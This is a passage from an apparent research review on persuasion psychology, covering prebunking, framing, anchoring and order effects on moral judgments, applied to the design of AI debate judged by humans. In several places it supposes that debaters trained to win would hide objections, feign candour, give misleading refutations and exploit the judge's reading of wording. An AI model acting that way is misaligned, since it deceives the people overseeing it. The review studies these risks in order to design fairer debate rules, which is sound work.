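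Debunking lowered trust in claims about the war by 6.1 percentage points. Prebunking lowered it by 4.5 points when people rated the claims immediately, but had no effect when they first saw the claims two weeks later. In the other experiment, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the effects were clear only for health claims. Debunking lowered trust in those claims by 8.3 points, and prebunking followed by an immediate rating lowered it by 5.9 points.

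The group that waited two weeks has no counterpart in a debate, where the second speaker follows within minutes. The fair comparison is between debunking and prebunking with an immediate rating. In that comparison, answering later was slightly more effective.

Two other large studies had similar results. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, labelled headlines true or false before, during or after people read them. A week later, people who had seen the labels afterwards were best at telling true headlines from false ones. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* found debunking slightly more effective than prebunking in an experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. The prebunk was a warning about misleading strategies in general, which may have put it at a disadvantage against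 a correction.

In all of these studies, researchers refuted false or misleading material, and nobody defended it afterwards. In a debate, the shopkeeper would reply to the doctor, so an early refutation might work less well than it did in these studies. It might also work better, because a debater can tailor the refutation to the judge.

### One speaker who presents both sides

When the doctor raises the shopkeeper's objection himself, his speech becomes what researchers call a *two-sided message*. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) found that two-sided messages that refute the objection tend to persuade people more than messages that leave it out. They also found that messages that mention the objection without answering it are sometimes less persuasive than those that leave it out.

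This result is awkward for AI debate. If the doctor knows of a serious objection that he can't fully answer, he would help the resident most by telling her so. But a debater trained on her votes would probably learn to keep quiet about the objection, or to offer a refutation that sounds better than it is.

The homeopathy experiments described earlier also included a one-sided message that explained only the scientific consensus. In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, more believers changed their minds after this message than after any of the four versions that also described studies favouring homeopathy. Three of those four did significantly worse on at least one measure. The four versions said that the evidence as a whole outweighed the favourable studies but didn't explain what was wrong with each study, so they were closer to mentioning the other side than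 to refuting it.

The best timing may be different when the listener's attitude is moral. In 2024, Xu and Petty reported that people with morally based attitudes became more open to an opposing message if it acknowledged their position, and that the acknowledgment worked better at the end of the message than at the beginning. If the resident already sees the charge as unfair to people on low pay, the doctor might do best to make his case first and acknowledge her concern last, rather than raise it early as he would for inoculation.

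But Xu and Petty measured how open people said they were to the other side, which is weaker than a change of mind. The homeopathy researchers also noticed that the version with the early acknowledgement opened with a statement that it would explain why wearing a mask was important. Readers already knew which side it would take, so the acknowledgement may have seemed less sincere.

A speaker can also disclose a damaging fact about his own side before his opponent does, which lawyers call *stealing thunder*. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this with mock jurors. Damaging evidence about a defendant did less harm when the defence revealed it before the prosecution did, apparently because the disclosure made the defence more credible. In later experiments by Williams and other colleagues, the tactic worked less well when the opposing lawyer pointed it out.

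Stealing thunder helps a debate in one way, because it rewards a debater for volunteering something the judge ought to know. If the doctor admits that the charge would cost a night cleaner £10 a shift, the resident learns a true and relevant fact. But she may give it less weight than if the shopkeeper had told her, although the cost to the cleaner is the same. A debater could also admit a small weakness to seem candid while hiding a large one.

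### Which debate rules help the first speaker

None of these researchers varied the rules of an AI debate, so everything under this heading is inference from their results.

Suppose the doctor and the shopkeeper have equally strong cases. Answering a case after it is made removes 40% of its force, and refuting it in advance removes 30%. These numbers are invented, but they match the evidence that answering afterward works somewhat better. If each side speaks once and the doctor goes first, he has to refute the shopkeeper's case in advance, while the shopkeeper can answer his afterward. The doctor's case keeps 60% of its force and the shopkeeper's keeps 70%, so going first is a disadvantage.

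Suppose the doctor also gets a closing speech. If he refutes the shopkeeper's case only then, both cases keep 60%. If he also refutes it in advance, and the two effects multiply, the shopkeeper's case keeps only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Advance refutation alone was too weak to make up for speaking first, but it gives the doctor a clear lead when he also speaks last.

Some evidence suggests that the effects combine. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) warned people not to trust AI-generated information, then had them read a misleading article. The warning alone did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A later correction did, but only the warning and the correction together removed it completely.

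The advantage also depends on how well the first speaker can guess the second speaker's arguments. The doctor might prepare for an argument about lost customers and then hear one about deliveries. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refuting the wrong arguments achieved nothing. Two AI debaters that are copies of the same model would rarely have this problem, since each could work out what it would say in the other's place. Refuting in advance may therefore be more useful to AI debaters than to human speakers.

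Simultaneous openings would remove much of the imbalance. If both debaters write their first statements without seeing the other's, both can refute in advance and answer later. The judge still has to read one statement before the other, so a developer would need to vary which comes first. This rule would not make the contest more honest, because each side can still misdescribe the other.

A *guaranteed reply* lets the shopkeeper say that the doctor got the argument wrong, and the mock trials suggest that pointing out a tactic can weaken it. But if both sides have the same word limit, a distortion that takes the doctor one sentence might take the shopkeeper a paragraph to correct, leaving less room for the shopkeeper's own case. Who has the last word also matters, since in the example above the shopkeeper had a reply and still fell behind.

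The strictest rule would ban the first speaker from describing the opponent's case until the opponent has presented it. The doctor could still say that most shoppers arrive on foot, which answers an objection in advance without attributing a weak version of it to the shopkeeper. A judge might struggle to enforce the ban, because a phrase such as "some people worry that" comes close to breaking it. The rule would also need an exception for damaging facts about the speaker's own side, or it would penalise the candour that speakers benefit from when they steal thunder.

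### Good arguments and bad ones

Whether refuting the shopkeeper in advance helps the resident depends on what the doctor refutes. Suppose the shopkeeper plans to cite a survey that counted the same closed shops twice. The resident is better off hearing about the mistake before she hears the survey, because otherwise she may think of reasons why the survey must be right. The meta-analysis *Debunking*, which covers 6,878 participants, found that misinformation persisted more after correction when people had come up with reasons to support it.

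Suppose instead that the shopkeeper has a good argument: small shops can't pass delivery costs on to their customers as supermarkets can. The doctor first tells the resident that shopkeepers always predict ruin and are always wrong. When she then hears the shopkeeper's argument, she may mistake it for the one she has already seen refuted. Banas and Rains's finding that protection extends to unmentioned arguments is worrying here, because it means people can resist an argument that nobody has answered.

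McGuire's truisms show that the treatment works whether or not the belief is true. One of them was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which health authorities no longer recommend. The students who resisted the attack on that belief kept believing what most doctors would now call bad advice.

Defenders of prebunking can point to better results from programmes that teach people to recognize manipulative tactics. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed several experiments on inoculation games and argued that the games didn't improve people's ability to tell true news from false. If so, players may have just become more sceptical of everything. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a method that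 separates the ability to tell reliable from unreliable content from a general tendency to distrust. Games and videos consistently improved the ability to tell them apart, and Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that they did not increase general distrust.

Most research of this kind takes place in laboratories, and van der Linden (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques*, warns that people may respond differently on social media. This matters less for debate, because a judge who reads what she is given is in much the same position as a laboratory participant. A more important difference is that educators refute tactics they believe are misleading, while a debater trained to win has a reason to attack whichever argument would most damage its case. When the opponent is honest, that argument will often be a good one.

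Priesol and colleagues found that debunking also made people trust true claims less, while prebunking did not. This counts in favour of prebunking, but all their refutations targeted false claims. An experiment closer to debate would have the first speaker refute a weak version of an argument that experts consider sound, then let the second speaker present the full argument and explain how it differs from the weak version. If judges still gave the argument less weight than judges who had heard only the full version, a guaranteed reply would not be enough to protect a good argument.

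## How wording and starting numbers move moral and policy judgments

Reversing the order of the speakers can't show whether the wording of the question affects a listener's judgment. Suppose a council asks whether drivers should pay to enter the city centre, and a resident listens to a doctor and a shopkeeper debate it. They will argue about payment whichever of them goes first. The council could instead have asked whether drivers should continue to pollute the centre for free, and the resident might have answered that question differently.

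### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. A group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes stated as lives saved, and a group of 155 read them stated as deaths.

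| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people are saved. Chosen by 72% | B: a 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody is. Chosen by 28% |
| Deaths | C: 400 people die. Chosen by 22% | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Chosen by 78% |

A and C have the same outcome, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 are saved. B and D are the same gamble. Yet most people in one group preferred the certain option, while most in the other preferred the gamble.

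Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life adds less to the judgment than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the impact of *n* lives is √*n*. For lives saved, the certain option is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option looks better. For deaths, the certain option counts as a loss of √400 = 20 and the gamble as a loss of 2/3 × √600 ≈ 16.3, so the gamble looks better. The wording matters because describing lives saved suggests a starting point in which everyone dies, while describing deaths suggests one in which everyone lives.

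In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems about money, people chose better when they saw the options combined. Participants first saw two choices side by side. One was between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most participants (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people saw the two combinations, all of them chose the better one.

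Combining the descriptions doesn't solve the disease problem in the same way. Both programmes save 200 lives on average, so someone who notices that her answers conflict knows she should change one of them, but not which one. She could reasonably prefer certainty or the gamble. If she keeps the answer she gave first, her considered view will depend on which wording she happened to see first.

### Replications and disputed causes

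The disease problem has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), 36 teams repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments. The disease problem was one of ten that replicated consistently, although the effect was clearly smaller than in 1981. In FORRT's replication database, the page on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists a 2021 experiment that found the effect for both real and hypothetical diseases. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal among university teachers and doctors, and professional philosophers show it too.

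Researchers disagree more about the cause. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die." If so, A really is better than C. In *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this idea with more precise wording and still found the effect.

The descriptions are also mismatched because option A mentions only the people who live and option C only the people who die, while both gambles mention good and bad outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 versions of such problems and found that the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions include. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions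 are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people and found that some effect remained even when every description was complete. So a debate judge who hears both that 200 people will live and that 400 will die may still be affected by the wording.

### The size of the effect on moral judgments

The disease problem is only one scenario, and it involves a gamble, which most moral questions don't. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In each experiment, researchers described a moral choice in terms of either its good outcomes or its bad ones. When different groups saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It was 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for other scenarios. The effect was similar for students and other participants, and for scenarios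 with and without a risk to life.

These figures are probably too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish large effects. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and suspiciously many results fell at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues estimated that 93 results were missing, added hypothetical results in their place, and recalculated the average effect as 0.22.

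This is a small effect. Suppose one person were picked at random from each group and their ratings of the same option were compared. If wording had no influence, the person who read the more favourable version would give the higher rating 50% of the time. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, that rises to 64% with an effect of 0.50 and 56% with an effect of 0.22. On a yes-or-no question, 0.22 is roughly the difference between 45% and 55% support. Nobody could reliably guess from one resident's answer which leaflet she had read, but a council's choice of leaflet might decide a close referendum on the driving charge.

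The difference between two groups doesn't show how many people would change their answers. If 45% of people shown one wording say yes and 55% of those shown another do, the second wording might move 10 people in 100 to yes, or it might move 30 to yes and 20 to no. An earlier review inferred from such differences that the wording leaves about 80% of people's moral intuitions unchanged, but McDonald and colleagues object that this doesn't follow. To find out, researchers must show the same people both versions, which they did in only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' analysis. Even then, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent.

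### Competing frames on policy questions

Politicians often emphasise different considerations, as when one leaflet presents the driving charge as a health measure and another as a cost to commuters. Researchers call this *emphasis framing*. They call describing the same number in two ways, as in the disease problem, *equivalence framing*, which is rare in political argument. Emphasis framing is less clearly a source of error, because it can remind readers of something relevant that they hadn't considered.

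In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on different types of political framing. On average, the frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in more realistic experiments where people were exposed to competing frames.

A large experiment suggests that framing can affect emotions more noticeably than attitudes to policy. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) covered 15,929 people in 84 countries, who read about either the danger of ignoring health advice or the protection it offered. The warnings made people more anxious but had little effect on their policy attitudes.

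Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault were among the first to test competing frames, in work published in 2004. They asked people whether the government should spend more to help the poor. Some heard that the spending would give poor people a chance to get ahead, others heard that it might mean higher taxes, and others heard both. People who heard only one frame shifted toward the view it supported, while those who heard both answered more in line with their general political outlook. The same pattern appeared when people were asked whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally.

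This is encouraging for debate, because there is always an opponent. But answering in line with one's principles is easiest when those principles don't conflict. The resident in the earlier example of the stove and van fees was drawn to two conflicting principles. Hearing the driving charge described as a health measure and as a burden on the poor would remind her of both, but would not show her which should give way.

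In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied when opposing frames cancel out. They first had people rate how effective different frames were, then asked other participants about a proposal to manage urban growth and about an extremist rally. Strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled, leaving average opinion near that of people who had seen neither. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

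They later found, in experiments from 2010, that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated the messages carefully as they arrived instead gave more weight to the first one. Haugtvedt and Wegener similarly found that careful thought can turn an advantage for the last message into an advantage for the first.

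### How far debaters would cancel each other's frames

A debate offers good conditions for framing effects to cancel out, because the judge gets both sides' descriptions within minutes. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of framing research that people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. If one debater says that nine in ten households will pay nothing, the other can reply that one in ten will have to pay.

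Opposing frames also need to be equally strong to cancel out. Suppose the best description of the driving charge as a health measure raises support by 15 percentage points, and the best description of it as a burden lowers support by 9. If two expert debaters used these descriptions, support would still rise by 6 points. The health case might be better, or a child fighting for breath might just be easier to remember than a cleaner waiting for a bus. Chong and Druckman's ratings can't separate these possibilities, because people rated how effective a frame was, and an effective frame isn't necessarily a good reason.

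Both debaters might also leave some of the wording unchallenged. They are answering a question that someone else wrote, and a question about a "charge" already suggests that driving is normally free. The debater defending the charge could challenge this, but only if that seemed more likely to win votes than using the time to talk about asthma. When neither side gains by challenging a frame, the judge may never notice it.

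Frames can move every judge without changing average support. If the health frame moves half the judges ten points towards the charge, and the burden frame moves the other half ten points away, the shifts cancel out. The reward would be fair over many judges, but any one judge's verdict would still be a poor guide to what she would think without the frames.

### Random numbers and prison sentences

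*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage themselves, and they gave higher answers after a high number than after a low one.

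Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether random numbers affect criminal sentencing. In experiments they published in 2006, German legal professionals read about a criminal case and proposed a sentence. In one version, about 50 of them determined the prosecutor's demand, in months, by rolling a pair of dice loaded to always come up 3 or 9. People who rolled a 9 proposed sentences of nearly eight months on average, compared with just over five months for people who rolled a 3. That gap of about two and a half months was roughly 40% of the six-month difference between the demands. Experience in criminal law didn't reduce the effect.

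In another of their experiments, a high demand made it easier for people to think of arguments against the defendant. This would explain how a meaningless number can influence a careful person. She rejects the number but keeps the true facts about the case that it brought to mind. It also explains why researchers have tried asking people to consider the opposite.

The experiment was small, and choosing a sentence for an invented defendant isn't the same as sentencing a real one. But there is other evidence that judges are susceptible to anchoring. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported an experiment in which US federal magistrate judges decided how much to award a seriously injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a plainly unfounded motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average,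 while the others awarded $1,249,000. In 2021, Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues pooled the research on anchoring in legal decisions and found a clear effect overall.

Anchors can influence the opposing side as well as the judge. German prosecutors propose a sentence before the defence does, and in 2005 Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported that defence lawyers moved their proposals towards the prosecutor's, which passed some of the prosecutor's influence on to the judge. An AI debater might do the same. If its opponent suggests a £25 driving charge, it might argue for £12 instead of the £5 it would otherwise have proposed, and the judge would then hear two high numbers.

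### Anchoring as a way to save time

Lieder and colleagues argue that anchoring can be a sensible use of limited time. On their account, a person starts with a number already in mind and adjusts it in small steps towards a better estimate. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less. The person stops when further accuracy isn't worth the effort, while the answer is still too close to the starting number.

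Suppose the resident would think a £5 charge fair if she had unlimited time, but she starts from the £25 an interviewer has just mentioned. Each moment of thought removes a fifth of her remaining error, and she stops when the next moment would improve her answer by less than her time is worth. If she values a moment at £1, she stops at about £9.20. If the interviewer had mentioned £3, she would not adjust at all, because the first moment of thought would improve her answer by only 40p. If she values a moment at only 20p, she reaches about £5.90 from the high number and £4.20 from the low one. The gap between her answers shrinks from £6.20 to £1.70, and it would approach zero if she placed no value on her time.

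The model therefore predicts that anchoring will weaken when people have more time and more reason to be accurate. Some of the evidence that Lieder and colleagues review fits this prediction well. People adjust less from the anchor when they are under time pressure, distracted or drunk. Anchors also affect people more when they are uncertain about the answer, and in one study anchors did not affect people who knew the subject well.

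Paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring when they came up with the starting number themselves, as when an American estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by adjusting down from 212°F. When an experimenter supplies the number, payment and warnings have usually failed to help. Experiments by Joseph Simmons and others in 2010 suggest this is because motivation increases adjustment only when people know which direction to adjust in. Someone who knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain can keep adjusting down, but a resident who has just heard £25 may not know whether a fair charge would be higher or lower.

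This is a problem for applying the model to questions of value. My £5 figure was an assumption, and the prediction about time depends on it. If the resident already has a stable sense of what is fair, more thought could bring her to it from either starting number. But if she forms that sense during the interview, the two answers may have nothing to converge on.

In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay an amount taken from the last two digits of their social security number for goods such as wine and a computer keyboard, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered more. But each student's prices were sensible relative to one another. Someone who offered too much for an ordinary wine offered even more for a better one. Later experiments found much weaker effects, so the size of the original result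 is in doubt. The pattern still illustrates how a person could defend a consistent set of judgments about charges and fees without noticing that a random number had set their level.

### Whether following a frame is a mistake

Some researchers doubt that people who respond to a frame are making an error. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can convey information. People are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty before someone poured water into it, and listeners can infer the glass's earlier state from the phrase. In 2006 Shlomi Sher and McKenzie called this *information leakage*. Logically equivalent descriptions can also give a listener different information about what the speaker considers normal or would recommend.

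On this account, the resident may be reasoning well when she prefers the leaflet that says nine in ten households will pay nothing. She might infer that most schemes charge more people, or that an official who has studied the scheme supports it. Lieder and colleagues argue similarly that it makes sense to treat an anchor as a clue, because in everyday conversation someone who asks whether a figure is above or below £25 usually has a reason for mentioning £25.

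McDonald and colleagues reply that researchers would have to show this case by case, and that truly equivalent frames would still reveal unreliable judgments. Anchoring provides the clearest cases, because a dice roll carries no information about a crime. The information account probably explains part of the effect of wording and of numbers mentioned in conversation, but it can't explain why random numbers also affect judgments.

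People may also have social reasons to follow a frame. In three experiments with 1,954 participants, *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing* found that observers thought less of people who chose the safe option when the outcomes were described as losses. An official who chose the certain option under both descriptions of the disease problem would be consistent but might lose the public's trust. That risk gives her a reason to consider how her choice will look, but it doesn't affect how many lives either programme would save.

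Information leakage is a weaker defence in AI debate than in ordinary conversation. A doctor who chooses to talk about lives saved may reveal what she honestly recommends. A debater trained to win chooses the description most likely to win, and the judge already knows which side it is on, so she learns little from its wording. The debater can exploit her habit of drawing conclusions from wording, which serves her well among honest speakers. For each description, she could ask how the debater would have described less favourable facts. If it would have found an equally attractive description, she should ignore the attractiveness and look only at the facts.

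## Whether expertise and time to reflect make moral judgments stable

If order and framing effects come from a lack of reflection, they should be much smaller among moral philosophers, who spend years comparing difficult cases, looking for principles that explain them, and answering objections.

### The runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people without graduate degrees. Everyone rated the acts in pairs of invented cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, and the researchers varied which case came first. The best-known pair comes from the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people:

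- **Switch:** someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
- **Push:** someone pushes a heavy person into the boxcar's path, which kills him but saves the five.

The table gives the share of each group that rated the two acts the same.

| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People without graduate degrees | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
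| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most of the shift is in judgments of Switch. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn diverting the boxcar too, whereas people who first accept the diversion usually still condemn the push.

Other pairs compared causing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reports that 38% of philosophers rated these two acts the same when the snatching came first and 25% when it came second. In a similar pair about oxygen, the effect was reversed, with 17% rating the acts the same when the harmful act came first and 29% when it came second.

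A third kind of pair concerned moral luck, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. Order had a smaller effect on these judgments. In one pair, 68% of respondents judged the lucky and unlucky acts the same when the lucky one came first, and 60% when it came second. In another, the figures were 62% and 66%. Across all three kinds of case, philosophers were no less sensitive to order than the other groups.

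### Principles that followed the cases

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the *doctrine of the double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine could explain why pushing is worse than diverting, because the pushed person's death is the means of saving the five, while the person on the sidetrack dies as a side effect.

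Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first, although all of them had read both cases by then. The gap was larger when the trolley and moral luck pairs were both ordered to encourage the same kind of answer. Support was 70% when both orders encouraged philosophers to distinguish the cases in each pair and 28% when both encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. The order of the trolley cases had no such effect on non-philosophers, perhaps because fewer of them saw the connection.

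This matters because reflective equilibrium uses principles to correct judgments about cases, as when Daniels's committee member gave up her first reaction to rationing by age. But suppose a philosopher sees Push first, condemns both acts, and rejects the doctrine because it would distinguish them. If she then checks her judgment about Switch against her rejection of the doctrine, the two will agree because both resulted from the order in which she saw the cases.

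Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill may show up mainly in finding principles to justify judgments that have the same causes as everyone else's. A reader of his blog objected that some philosophers think people should derive their principles from cases. Schwitzgebel replied that someone could reach a true principle this way, but that philosophers wouldn't endorse the influence of the cases' order if they knew about it.

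### Reflection, familiarity and claimed expertise

Philosophers might make more stable moral judgments when they have to slow down, or when they know the cases well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both possibilities with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. This group also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else.

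The instructions did change people's answers. In the reflective group, 39% rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Switch came second. Instead of Push, some participants saw a trapdoor case, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of the boxcar. Of these participants, 46% rated the trapdoor case and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 70% did when Switch came second.

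The wording of the disease problem also had a large effect. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices moved closer to an even split. Some may have just repeated the choice they had made a minute earlier.

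Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the trolley cases the same rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second, while among the remaining philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that ethicists are more affected by order. Some of the expert groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

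The 2012 finding about principles did not replicate. Support for the doctrine of the double effect was 59% among philosophers who had seen Switch first and 62% among those who had seen it second. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to those of the first experiment and had not heard of such research, which is too few for a good comparison. The cases did influence opinions about a different principle. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So there is some evidence that cases shape philosophers' principles, but the most striking example, the 2012 finding, is much less secure than the effects on judgments about the cases themselves.

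### What the critics say about the experts

Regina Rini objected to the 2012 experiment, arguing that philosophers who know these cases should remember what they think of them. Peter Singer, for example, has argued for decades that people who would save a drowning child should also help distant people in poverty. He wouldn't need to work out his answer if asked about it, so the order of the questions shouldn't matter. Rini suggested that the philosophers who showed order effects were probably those who had never settled on a view. This would be harmless if they didn't rely on their reactions to these cases in their work.

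*Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* objects that Rini gives no evidence for her empirical premises, and so rejects her conclusion that the experiments were invalid. The 2015 experiment provided some evidence by asking philosophers whether their opinions had been stable, and those who said yes were just as sensitive to order. Rini replied that philosophers may not like to call their professional opinions unstable, and that researchers should instead test people whose published arguments rely on these intuitions. Schwitzgebel himself doubts that the most prominent writers on the trolley problem would change their answers with the order, but nobody has shown how much expertise a person needs before order stops affecting their answers.

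Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people who rate the first case before reading the second may learn something from the first that properly changes how they see the second. A stricter test would ask for an opinion only after people had read everything. Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases in a few minutes, and that the question about the doctrine of the double effect passed the stricter test because it came at the end. This is a good answer to the worry about learning, but the double-effect result is the one that failed to recur in 2015.

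Experts may also resist some biases and not others. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to test a different framing effect. In one, a shark is swimming toward five people, and a man can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should do this. For some, the question ended by saying that the five would be saved, and for others, that the fisherman would be killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. The framing of the disease problem affected both groups.

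This is the best evidence of an advantage for experts, but it isn't strong. Averaged over the five scenarios, philosophers showed a smaller effect than laypeople, but the difference could have been due to chance. Wiegmann also accepted in an online discussion that the result for the shark scenario would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. Anyone recruiting expert judges for AI debate would therefore have to test them for each bias separately rather than rely on a doctorate in ethics.

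### Cases that move others without moving themselves

The trolley results suggest that order affects some cases much more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed the same pattern in earlier research and designed an experiment to demonstrate it. Fifty people in Göttingen read five cases in which a railway employee could save three workers by causing one stranger's death. The cases ranged in small steps from pushing the stranger off a bridge to redirecting the train with a switch. Half the participants started with the push and the other half with the switch.

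| Share who agreed that the employee should act | Switch first, push last | Push first, switch last |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 68% | 32% |
| Push | 24% | 20% |

Most people accepted the switch when they read about it first, but most rejected it when they read about the push first. Reading about the switch first made almost no difference to opinions about the push. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three then accepted the switch. Of the 17 who began by accepting the switch, 11 then rejected the push.

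Wiegmann and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions more than permissions. Someone who forbids the push may think of the rule that nobody may kill an innocent person, and then apply it to every later case. Someone who permits the switch has less reason to think of a rule that would affect later judgments. The other is that the push produces a strong emotional reaction that influences later judgments and that earlier judgments can't easily change. Their experiment couldn't separate these explanations, and they suggest that both may be right.

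With only 25 people in each order, the size of the effect is uncertain. The small steps between the cases probably enlarged the effect, because they made it hard to say where the cases began to differ. But the asymmetry also appeared in the much larger group in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment. The average rating of Switch was one point worse on the seven-point scale when it came second, while the rating of Push changed by only 0.3 points.

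If asymmetries like this occur in policy debates, alternating which side speaks first won't remove them. Suppose a debater opposing the driving charge begins with a case almost everyone condemns, such as charging a patient to reach the hospital, and moves in small steps towards charging a commuter. The debater defending the charge might begin with one that almost everyone accepts and gain nothing from it. Over many debates, each side would open equally often, but only one would benefit from opening. A fair test of order would need to vary the examples as well as the speakers, since the effect depends on which cases the judge hears first.

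### How many people change their minds

Whether these effects make moral judgments unreliable depends on how many judgments they change. Demaree-Cotton estimates this number in reply to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about framing. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in another. When the stranger version came first and the friend version last, 88% of people judged the lie to the friend worse. When the order was reversed, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that order changed the answer for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

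Demaree-Cotton repeated the calculation for other experiments on wording and order. In those with a significant effect, an average of 80% of people would have kept their judgment. She thinks intuitions may therefore be reliable enough to trust until there is a reason not to. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable error rate was 45%. Demaree-Cotton also expects smaller effects on everyday questions about which people have strong opinions, because researchers have found smaller framing effects on such questions outside ethics.

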